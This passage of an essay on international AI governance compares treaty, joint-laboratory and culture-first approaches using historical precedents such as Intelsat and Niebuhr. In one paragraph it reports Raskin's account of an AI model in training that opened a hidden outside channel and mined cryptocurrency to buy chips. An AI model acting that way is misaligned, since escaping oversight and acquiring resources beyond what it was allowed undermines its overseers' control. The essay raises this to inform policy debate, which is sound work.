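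Belfield also proposes building his American-led partnership in stages. It would start with a pilot project, make larger investments based on the results, and then absorb the remaining projects. Brundage hopes that every country will eventually join the coalition. He wants the United States to lead from the start, and he thinks the coalition cannot put off the question of China for long.

### Whether shared work creates trust

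A joint project seems to require trust that rivals lack. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist, offered a way around this in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He doubted that states would make peace by adopting a shared constitution, since they would have to give up sovereignty before they trusted each other. He proposed separate international agencies for practical tasks, such as transport, each with only the authority its task required. As people got used to working together and came to depend on the results, he argued, cooperation would spread to other tasks. Political scientists call this argument functionalism.

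If Mitrany was right, institutions can work before culture changes, because working in them changes the culture. In the worked example, shared work would raise q, A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back, even without a penalty.

CERN gives this some support, since European states founded it nine years after a war in which many of them had fought each other. But they had other reasons to cooperate by then, so it's hard to say how much trust the laboratory created. CERN also suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so working together on physics did not prevent political conflict from affecting the laboratory.

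Functionalism works best for tasks that governments are happy to leave to experts, and frontier AI is increasingly not one of them. The Centre for Future Generations gives politicians seats on its board for this reason, arguing that an apparently neutral board would only invite covert influence. Mitrany's argument therefore supports shared safety research, or Brundage's first two stages, better than it supports jointly building superintelligence straight away. Functional cooperation also takes time to build trust, which might grow more slowly than AI improves.

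### Intelsat and its votes

Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a commercial precedent to a scientific one. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global communications satellite system. President Kennedy announced the plan for the system in May 1961. Congress created a company, COMSAT, in 1962 to carry it out with other countries, and the United States and its partners signed interim agreements in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

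Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they got service, a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and bought the technology from outside companies through competition. Members' votes depended on their expected use, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. When the agreement took effect, its annex listed 19 members with these shares:

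| Member | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten other European members | 5.7 |

(Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, which looks like a slip. New members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. Starting from 61, the United States could fall to 50.6 per cent, which fits the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 that Forethought reports. Starting from 60.1, it could have lost its majority.)

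The United States could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so if the United States wanted to award a contract that the Europeans opposed, it would be 4 percentage points short with all three on its side. France alone could make up the difference, but the proposal would fail if every European member refused.

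After 60 days without agreement, however, the requirement for contracts, budgets and launches fell from 12.5 to 8.5 per cent, exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. A united Europe could therefore delay these decisions by only two months, though it could block other important decisions indefinitely. If everyone else sided with the United States, the seven largest European members had to vote together to block a decision. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

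### Forethought's plan for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

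The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that cooperate would receive 10 per cent, and new members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

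How much power the two-thirds rule gives the allies depends on who buys shares, because companies that buy them don't get votes. The United States and all the other founders together have 67 per cent, only just enough to pass a decision, so one ally could block it if newcomers were also opposed. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds alone. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain it.

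The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would promise not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. Countries outside the project that accepted the same limit would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that refused. Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

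Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) mainly proposes giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States run the rest. It also argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI that automates AI research, while speeding up helpful ones such as forecasting. One note in the series proposes a convention that would take effect when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought is tentative about all these ideas and doesn't plan to pursue most of the work further.

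### Why the United States might agree

The United States could have built a satellite system alone and faced little foreign pressure to share it, but it chose to work with partners. It wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that mainly served rich countries. In exchange for control at the start, it promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from the American company COMSAT.

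Forethought expects the attractions of a joint AGI project to the United States to include shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also make threats. The Dutch could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and other democracies could start their own programme, so a European laboratory might be a useful bargaining tool even if it never reached the frontier. Forethought thinks such threats would become more believable once governments saw AGI coming. Its plan is therefore most likely to succeed if American leaders come to expect a sudden leap in AI, but Forethought thinks they probably won't.

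Forethought admits four important differences between satellites and AGI:

- **The benefits are far larger.** Allies might accept a small share of something enormous, but countries left out would have more to fear.
- **The military uses matter more.** The United States may refuse to share the technology, and existing law could make sharing difficult.
- **Governments are less involved.** Public agencies developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead AI and own most of the chips.
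- **The United States depends more on its allies.** They could demand better terms, which might also make negotiations slower.

Forethought doesn't think these differences invalidate the comparison. The military difference seems the most serious. Intelsat's members could share civilian satellites while their armed forces ran separate ones, but it is harder to separate the civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI.

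The promise to renegotiate is also weaker for AGI. In the 1960s the Europeans expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so they could count on a stronger bargaining position later. A country that controlled the first superintelligence might become more dominant each year, and nobody could then make it give up votes.

### One more racer

Intelsat was also a way of competing with the Soviet Union, which stayed out and launched a small rival system in 1971. Intelsat therefore shows that allies can share a strategic technology on unequal terms, but not that rivals can.

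If A and B merge but C carries on alone, the race continues between two larger and better-funded sides. Forethought accepts that a democratic coalition is less likely than a United Nations project to include China, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. To address this, it proposes to ban frontier training outside the project and use trade to back the ban. But members would still have to know whether outsiders were complying, so the joint project would need much of the inspection regime it was supposed to replace.

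Brundage relies more on the project staying ahead of outsiders. He expects it to absorb ideas from everywhere, keep some of them secret, and monitor outsiders through ordinary intelligence work. He concedes that outsiders' progress would limit how long the project could slow down. He accepts that his plan resembles the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and that it might fail too.

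The lead might be short. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, a run three times larger gives a lead of one year, and a run ten times larger gives about two. Rivals who bought more chips in the meantime would shorten these leads. Forethought admits that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this in exchange for more control over its development. The project would therefore begin by speeding up AI development, and would make the race worse if the chance to slow down never came.

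### Power inside the project

A successful joint project raises a different worry. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI follows. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought sees this as a reason to involve several governments, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Sceptics can reply that having more than one project is the surest protection.

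Brundage proposes concentrating the machines but spreading out the decisions. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour. People chosen at random might make some of the choices, because a government with a secret project could otherwise use its vote to slow everyone else down. Forethought adds physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. Encrypted pieces of the model's weights would be spread among the nine founding countries, and six would be needed to decrypt them.

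It isn't clear that this last check would work. A computer needs the weights to run the model, and Brundage says that the most theft-resistant parts of current chips can't hold a full-sized model. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might therefore get the weights. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes more detailed safeguards against accidents. She wrote them for a project under the US government and takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but an international project could adopt most of them.

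Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a single designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, and ultimately from a board of technical experts. The US president could also order an immediate halt. The team would have to give the board a safety case before training began, after the main training phase, before the project used the model internally, whenever the model gained new permissions, and before resuming a halted run. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

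Staff could also object through a formal dissent channel like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews the objection. An objector could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so the people managing the risks would not be the only ones measuring them.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could follow such rules more faithfully than competing companies, because no domestic rival could overtake it during a pause. She doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for systems far beyond today's, so she thinks pauses will probably be necessary. But she warns that a project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that a foreign adversary would overtake it. An international board would face the same temptation while a serious competitor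 remained outside the project.

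## The case that culture must change first

A treaty and a joint laboratory both need governments that want them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and Brundage's plan begins with companies and governments that already intend to take part. People who put culture first see this lack of will as the real problem. They think better-drafted proposals achieve little while the people who would have to create and obey an institution still expect a race and admire whoever is winning it.

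### The argument after Hiroshima

In May 1946 Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans (Open Culture, *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video*, 2023). He wrote that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". He also asked for $200,000 at once for a national campaign to persuade people that humanity needed "a new type of thinking" to survive (Today in Science History, *Unleash Quotes*).

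Einstein wanted an international institution quickly, though he is easily mistaken for someone who thought attitudes had to change first. In January 1946 he declared that only a world government could bring peace, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. He suggested that one American, one Briton and one Russian negotiate it, and Time's *Einstein on Politics* reports that he had no hope of achieving it gradually.

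Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who wrote widely on international politics, thought this kind of plan put the steps in the wrong order. Niebuhr (1942) had contrasted idealists, who wanted a world government, with realists, who doubted that anyone could create one. *World Government vs. World Community* (Fagley, 1946) describes how the atomic bomb revived the idealists' campaigns and dismayed the groups that saw the United Nations as the attainable next step. Niebuhr gave his fullest answer in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949).

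Niebuhr argued that nobody can create a government by decree, although a tyrant can sometimes impose one, and that a government has only a limited ability to unite people who are not already fairly united. Most people obey the law out of habit, loyalty and a sense of mutual obligation, which leaves the police to deal with the few who don't. He compared a government's police power to an arm, which can't put the community's body back together if that body is in pieces. He also pointed out that the American states had fought a war side by side before they adopted the constitution that advocates of world government liked to cite.

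Niebuhr also considered whether fear of the bomb could create the missing community. He thought fear of a common enemy had often united peoples, but he knew of no case in which peoples had formed a community because they feared each other. The same distinction matters for AI. Fear will keep Washington and Beijing apart if Washington mainly fears that Beijing will build superintelligence first, but AI is closer to a common enemy if both fear the system itself. Much current campaigning tries to replace fear of the rival with fear of the system.

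Niebuhr is a less comfortable ally for the culture-first view than he looks, because he didn't expect nations to undergo the change of heart that would make world government work. Moore (2020), in *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence*, describes him as a strong supporter of the United Nations who doubted that nations would give up their interests for a higher good. He valued the Security Council veto because it let the great powers cooperate where they agreed and stopped the organisation from moving where they didn't. By that standard, the veto that MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China over inspections of suspected sites fits the little community that exists between them. He may also have come to think that a modest institution was not enough. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports, in a 2008 essay, that around 1960 both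 Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary. (Something can be necessary and still be out of reach.)

Other writers thought an institution could develop slightly ahead of its community. *Problem of World Government* suggests that an international organisation can gradually acquire authority nobody delegated to it, as long as the gap between law and social reality never grows too wide. Belfield's staged path for AI follows the same pattern. If this is possible, the dispute is about how far law can get ahead of social reality before people stop following it.

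### Why inspection depends on culture

In the worked example, culture appeared only as c, the amount by which conscience and disapproval reduce the payoff from racing. This understates culture's role, because p, the chance of catching a racer, and F, the penalty, also depend on what people are willing to do.

Suppose a laboratory starts a secret training run and inspectors can learn of it only from staff. Ten engineers know enough to report it. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is about 18 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, it is about 89 per cent. Under the same treaty, with a penalty of 5 in both cases, the engineers' greater willingness to report raises the expected penalty from 0.9, at which racing is always the better choice, to 4.5, at which restraint always is.

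Penalties work similarly. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so a government will punish a useful trading partner only if its officials, and perhaps its voters, think the offence is serious. A treaty that unconvinced governments signed under pressure could therefore have inspectors, deadlines and a list of sanctions, and still fail whenever somebody had to act.

The argument is weaker when many people know about the secret run. If 100 people know and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. A project that needs a large staff therefore can't rely on secrecy, even in a fairly indifferent culture, unless the government frightens everyone into silence at once. In that case the chances are no longer independent and the calculation fails.

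### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, is a standard account of how norms of conduct spread between states. It describes three stages (emergence, cascade and internalisation), with a tipping point between the first two. For advanced AI, the norm would be that nobody should build a system they cannot reliably control.

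A norm emerges because particular people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, decide that something is wrong and set out to persuade others. They need an organisation to speak from and a way of describing the problem that makes ordinary behaviour look unacceptable. They also have to compete with existing norms. Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, describes one such norm in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*. He says that people in Silicon Valley commonly think their values are better than everyone else's, so they have a moral obligation to build the technology first. Developers who believe this feel that racing is right, so their c in the worked example is negative. A campaign would have to overcome that belief before it could make them feel that racing is wrong.

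Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm rarely reaches the tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it, and that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. A third of the 193 members of the United Nations is about 65 countries, but if 65 countries without a frontier laboratory condemned uncontrollable AI, the AI race would continue. The United States and China are critical, and the few countries that make advanced chips or the machines that print them may be too.

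In the cascade, governments adopt the norm even without much pressure at home, because they want other governments' approval and don't want to be the odd one out. A minister might find it embarrassing to host a laboratory that couldn't show its systems were under control. Companies might compete to look careful. But the easiest way to avoid embarrassment is to make a declaration, so a cascade can spread declarations much faster than it changes which AI systems developers train.

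Once a norm is internalised, people stop arguing about it, and professional training, law and routine sustain it. If a norm against starting uncontrollable AI systems were internalised, an AI engineer would regard starting one much as a structural engineer regards skipping the load calculations, and few officials would even suggest it to a president. Many scholars think the taboo on using nuclear weapons works like this.

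The order of events in this account counts against waiting for culture to finish changing before starting diplomacy. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that most norms have to enter international rules or organisations before they can reach a tipping point, because written rules settle what counts as a violation and how others should respond. For AI, the sequence would be persuasion, then a code or a modest treaty, then a cascade of states adopting the norm, and finally automatic compliance. On this account, a treaty would fail without any persuasion, and persuasion might also fail if it never produced written rules.

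### Raskin on common knowledge

Raskin's argument begins with incentives. The Trajectory's *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination* summarises his view that new powers set off races to exploit them, and that without coordination those races tend towards harm. He wants people who could change the incentives to see where the race leads and to know that everyone else sees it too, which game theorists call common knowledge.

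He expects the race to change once everybody's fear of losing together exceeds each player's fear of losing to a rival. Suppose, in the worked example, that both developers lose D if either one races, and that there is no other penalty. A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is greater than 2 / (1 + D). With D at 3, A must be more than 50 per cent sure that B will hold back. With D at 9, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Greater fear therefore means A needs less trust in B to hold back, but A still has to know that B is frightened too, so briefing each side separately and in secret would not be enough.

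In Raskin's argument, the culture of government elites matters most. He says that an AI model in training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, opened a hidden channel to the outside and mined cryptocurrency to buy more chips. When he asked how many people in a United Nations audience of 100 or 200 had heard of examples like this, two or three raised their hands. He found this terrifying but also hopeful, because leaders who don't know about the danger haven't yet chosen to ignore it.

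In his plan, a documentary or a talk reaches influential people, they reach heads of government, and negotiations follow. He asks why nobody has locked delegates from 100 countries in a hotel for six weeks until they produced an agreement. Ordinary people would vote against politicians who take money from AI companies, and act as a "collective immune system" by objecting whenever somebody calls the race unstoppable.

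Raskin's favourite precedent is *The Day After*, an American television film about nuclear war. He says that it depressed President Reagan and made room for the "Reykjavik accords". Reagan did write in his diary that the film, which aired in November 1983, left him depressed, but his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik ended without an agreement. The two leaders signed a treaty abolishing one class of missiles in December 1987. That was four years after the film aired, and the Soviet Union had changed leaders in between, so it's hard to say how much the film contributed.

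Raskin's newer example is the age limits that governments are placing on social media. Australia acted first, and other countries then followed or promised to follow. By his count, a quarter of the world's population now lives in a country that protects children this way, though he includes countries that have only announced limits. He says this would have seemed very hard two years earlier. The spread does look like a cascade, but Australia gave no rival a strategic advantage by keeping its children off social media. The cascade also started with a law, and other governments changed their expectations after one government had acted, so the example supports putting institutions first at least as well as it supports Raskin's view.

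### The belief that nobody can stop it

Raskin compares calling AI inevitable to casting a spell, because people who believe that nothing can be done do nothing, and the belief comes true. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of AGI gives the industry's present course a "veneer of inevitability", since people assume that if one company doesn't build it, another will. In its view, this gives governments an excuse for inaction while existing systems affect their citizens, and lets companies keep attracting investment by presenting AGI as always close.

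AI Now mainly criticizes policymakers. It describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's chief enabler, through investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate. Officials who stopped treating the race as inevitable would have to defend those choices, and could reverse them without first negotiating with anyone abroad.

This criticism holds in the middle range of the worked example, where the race's inevitability is only a belief and persuading both developers to drop it would end the race. When x is below 1, people who call the race inevitable are describing it accurately, and urging optimism won't help. The critics therefore need to show that developers are in the middle range, and what executives say about pausing is only weak evidence of that.

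Raskin and AI Now agree about inevitability but disagree about AI itself. AI Now thinks the industry exaggerates what its systems can do, and cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This part of its case has held up less well than the rest, since Raskin reports that by 2026 people inside the leading laboratories hardly wrote code any more and directed AI systems to do it. AI Now also argues that warnings about human extinction help the industry by making flawed products look all-powerful and encouraging the United States to keep them from China.

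That objection applies directly to Raskin's campaign. He answers that developers are releasing an "invasive species" rather than building a weapon they could control, so nobody gains by being first. Even so, an official who hears that AI will be immensely powerful and impossible to control may remember only that it will be powerful. The disagreement also makes it harder to state a single norm. Raskin wants people to condemn a race towards systems that could escape control, while AI Now wants them to stop organising policy around such systems at all.

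### A public campaign and an encyclical

David Wood, a British futurist, aims at the general public. Wood (2025), in *Choose coordination not chaos*, proposes a worldwide campaign with a slogan that promises abundance, because he finds "Pause AI" too negative. He blames the failure of coordination so far on five obstacles:

- fear that controls would make the future poorer or hand it to another country, such as China
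- ignorance of how dangerous the present course is
- worry that global coordination would turn into a global dictatorship
- the belief that coordination is hopeless without such a dictatorship
- the power of large technology companies to ignore half-hearted democratic efforts

Four of these are beliefs or fears, which explains why he starts with persuasion.

Wood wants to turn public approval into pressure through reputation scores. People, companies and countries would get ratings for what they actually do about AI safety. Others would shun those with poor ratings and anyone who kept dealing with them. If they shunned only those with poor ratings, a supplier could make good money from a laboratory that everyone else avoided. If it worked, the scheme would raise c without an inspectorate.

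But the participants would first have to agree on which kinds of AI to discourage, how to calculate the scores and what consequences a bad score should have. Those decisions would make up a good part of a treaty. Wood accepts that reputation won't stop everybody. He would begin with small agreements, such as keeping AI away from the launch of nuclear weapons, and expand them as confidence builds. States would enforce the rules at home, and a group including the G7, China and India would use sanctions against countries that refused to join. He also wants unanimity among the jurisdictions with the most powerful developers, so a public campaign could succeed in most of the world and still need Washington and Beijing to agree.

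Pope Leo XIV has a much larger audience. His first encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's letter on workers and capital (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

Leo wants AI "disarmed", meaning freed from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. According to an editorial in The Irish Times (2026), he condemns the "idolatry of profit" in the companies that drive AI and calls for international regulation and an agreement to prohibit the automated conduct of war. He also wants armies to be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision, so that nobody can blame the machine. He wants moral change and new rules together, without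 making either wait for the other.

The encyclical supports a norm against uncontrollable AI only indirectly, since in The Irish Times's account Leo is mostly concerned with dignity, work, children and war. It might still give campaigners the kind of platform Finnemore and Sikkink thought norm entrepreneurs needed. Raskin says his organisation has been talking with the Vatican, and that his co-founder Tristan Harris was there the week the encyclical came out. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical "updates and anchors international norms" on social justice and the laws of war. Those laws come from treaties, so this moral appeal draws on older institutions.

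### Whether the claim could turn out wrong

The claim that culture must change first can be too vague to be proved wrong. Its supporters can explain a treaty's collapse by saying that culture hadn't changed enough, and a treaty's success by saying that it had. To make the claim testable, they have to say in advance what result would count against it.

| Whose culture | The change | What would count against the claim |
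|---|---|---|
| The public | Most people want the race slowed | They want it, and governments carry on anyway |
| AI developers | Researchers refuse to build systems they can't control, and colleagues respect them for it | Many refuse, and companies simply replace them |
| Government elites | Officials see an uncontrollable system as a danger to their own side | Rival states sign and keep an inspected agreement while officials still judge success by their lead |

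Existing evidence already counts somewhat against the first version. Raskin cites a poll in which only 5 per cent of Americans favoured developing AI as fast as possible without regulation, and he accepts that the change in public mood has not slowed development. Defenders can reply that an opinion isn't yet a norm, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without punishing anyone at an election. That reply is fair, but defenders should then measure the norm by votes, career choices and boycotts, and say how much of each they expect to be enough.

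Elites are the more promising group, but the change they need may not be cultural. A president could conclude that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the winners, and still think about rivalry and national greatness exactly as before. If that change of belief is enough, a convincing intelligence briefing could produce it, and Einstein's new modes of thinking would be unnecessary. Culture-first advocates can answer that one leader's belief stops guiding policy when that leader leaves office, whereas a norm would bind the successor too. This is one of their better arguments, since MIRI's halt might have to last for decades.

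### How fast norms can move

Raskin thinks the next 12 to 18 months will largely decide where AI goes. Wood accepts that governance might take decades to become effective, and finds the record on climate change discouraging. Even if advocates of deep cultural change are right that it is needed, it could therefore come too late.

They answer that norms can change quickly once people see what others think. Mark Granovetter, an American sociologist, explained how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), and his reasoning carries over to a laboratory. Suppose ten researchers dislike a dangerous project, but each will refuse to work on it only after a certain number of colleagues have refused. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on. The first refuses, the second follows, and soon all ten have stopped. But if the second researcher needs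 two others instead of one, the first refuses and nobody joins in, even though the ten people's opinions are almost the same as before. Raskin has something like this in mind when he speaks of a hidden consensus that campaigners only have to make visible.

Experiments give this some support. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues had small online groups settle on a name for a face in a photograph, then added people who kept pushing a different name. When this committed minority reached about a quarter of the group, it could usually get everyone else to switch. But nobody in such a group has a reason to hold out once the others have switched, whereas a developer does whenever x is below 1, because racing benefits it most when everyone else has stopped. The experiment is therefore a decent model of the middle range but a poor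 one of everything below it.

Tipping has two further drawbacks as a strategy. First, a tiny difference in one person's threshold can decide the outcome, so nobody can plan when a cascade will happen, and a campaign that is about to succeed can look the same as one that will fail. Second, restraint can collapse as quickly as it spreads. Raskin recalls that Google held back a system at least as good as ChatGPT because of the risks. Once OpenAI released ChatGPT, everybody rushed to compete, and any norm of caution among the large laboratories collapsed.

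### A norm on one side only

A norm in one country may not bind its rival, and in the worked example, when only one side had a conscience, the other side benefited. The Irish Times supports the pope's call for international regulation but says the Trump administration is unlikely to sign up, and the Vatican has even less influence in Beijing.

Raskin first replies that the United States started the race and still drives it. He thinks China is more focused on spreading AI through its society than on building the most advanced system. If he is right, an American norm of restraint would by itself slow frontier development, though perhaps only briefly, given how soon Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up. Officials who had never thought about a lead in superintelligence could then see it as worth having.

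His second reply is that he expects "coordination by self-interest". President Trump and President Xi don't need to share values if each can see that an AI system outside anyone's control threatens his own power. Wood likewise expects reluctant countries to recognise their own interest, with the help of pressure and sanctions. These replies are reasonable but concede a lot, because they rely on leaders having accurate information and a coalition imposing sanctions, rather than on Beijing and Washington coming to condemn the same things.

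A more modest version of the culture-first view survives this objection. Rivals can hold the same norm for different reasons. American officials might condemn uncontrollable AI because it could kill their citizens, and Chinese officials because the Communist Party tolerates no power it can't direct. Niebuhr's common enemy, here uncontrollable AI, would substitute for a common morality. Each side would still have to believe that the other meant it, without being able to observe the other's motives. Because each could check whether a laboratory had stopped a training run only if it were given access, even a norm that both sincerely held would probably need some inspection before either relied on it.

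## The case that rival interests are the obstacle and a crisis the likely opening

Raskin expects Washington and Beijing to coordinate out of self-interest once they see the danger. Realists, who explain state behavior mainly by the pursuit of power and security, expect self-interest to prevent coordination. They see the obstacle as rivalry, rather than the lack of a good treaty text or a shared conscience, because each country wants to be ahead of the other and no agreement can give that to both.

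### Why a state counts its rival's gains

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer made the argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state can do others some harm, no state can be certain what another intends, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. He concludes that even a state with no aggressive aims will try to be stronger than its neighbours, because it can't be sure of their intentions and has nobody to call for help.

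The uncertainty about intentions is a problem for people who put norms first, because even a sincere change of heart in Beijing might not last. Mearsheimer points out that a state's intentions can be benign one day and malign the next. He also doesn't expect much from institutions, because he thinks powerful states write the rules to suit themselves.

Mearsheimer names two obstacles to cooperation. One is fear of cheating, which inspectors can reduce. The other is concern about relative gains, or whether a deal will help a state's rival more than the state itself.

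To see the effect of this concern in the worked example, suppose A and B are now states, and each subtracts a fraction k of the other's payoff from its own. As before, x is the expected penalty for racing plus the loss from a guilty conscience.

| Weight on the rival's payoff (k) | Racing always pays when x is below | Restraint always pays when x is above | Value of mutual restraint to each |
|---|---|---|---|
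| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With k at 0, real inspection gave an x of 2.8, which was enough to secure mutual restraint. With k at 0.5, the same inspection leaves both states racing. With k at 1, the middle range disappears, so trust no longer helps. Mutual restraint is then worth no more than mutual racing, because neither side gains on the other, so the two states would have no reason to set up an inspectorate. Better treaty design and better norms raise x but don't lower k.

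An actual agreement would also have to set the level of the limit. China would resent a freeze at today's level because it would preserve the American lead, while the United States would resent losing that lead under a cap far below the frontier.

Mearsheimer accepts that the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War, and says rivals can cooperate when a deal roughly matches their relative power and addresses worries about cheating. An AI treaty of that kind would be a bargain between Washington and Beijing. MIRI's draft more or less becomes such a bargain once each has a veto.

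### The security dilemma

States that want only safety can still end up in a race. The standard explanation, from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade, whether or not Britain intended to. The problem is severe for AI because a system that finds weaknesses in American software so that engineers can repair them can also find weaknesses in Chinese software.

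Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". But if superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, a state that held back while its rival raced might get no second chance. If A loses 20 instead of 2 by holding back alone, and k is set back to 0, then at an x of 1.5 A needs to be 97 per cent sure that B will hold back, up from 50 per cent. Even at an x of 2.8, it needs to be 91 per cent sure.

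### The institutionalist reply

Keohane and Martin replied to Mearsheimer in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). He had forecast in 1990 that NATO might fall apart and the European Community might weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, and they pointed out that both were instead taking in new members. They also asked why governments would spend so much on institutions that made no difference.

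Keohane and Martin's main argument is that institutions provide information. Realists say that states must assume the worst because they can't know what others are doing. An institution that tells them can make it safe to assume something better, in military matters as well as in trade. It can also show states how the gains from a deal are being divided, which is what a state worried about relative gains wants to know. Where several deals would work but each side prefers a different one, an institution can make one the obvious choice, which Keohane and Martin call a "constructed focal point".

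Keohane and Martin's evidence comes from friendlier settings than the AI race. They cite research showing that treaty rules on ships' tanks sharply reduced deliberate oil pollution at sea. They also defend Martin's study of the Falklands War, when Britain's partners in the European Community kept their sanctions on Argentina in exchange for British concessions on the Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer thought this deal was easy because nobody's core interests were at stake. Keohane and Martin replied that it caused intense conflict at home for some governments. Still, none of those governments was giving up a weapon that might decide its future.

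They concede that institutions won't matter between two states whose interests conflict perfectly, which is the bottom row of the table. They also rely on the political scientist Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains rarely block cooperation if more than two states are involved or if the gains from cooperating are large. The first condition helps little here, because American and Chinese developers dominate the frontier. The second may hold, since the gain from stopping together is enormous if the alternative is extinction. So the dispute depends on how dangerous the leaders of two countries think AI is. In a later article, *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis argued that the two schools really disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary, rather than how much there is.

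### Four barriers and one way past them

In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have seen the problem coming and still can't agree. They name four barriers to agreement.

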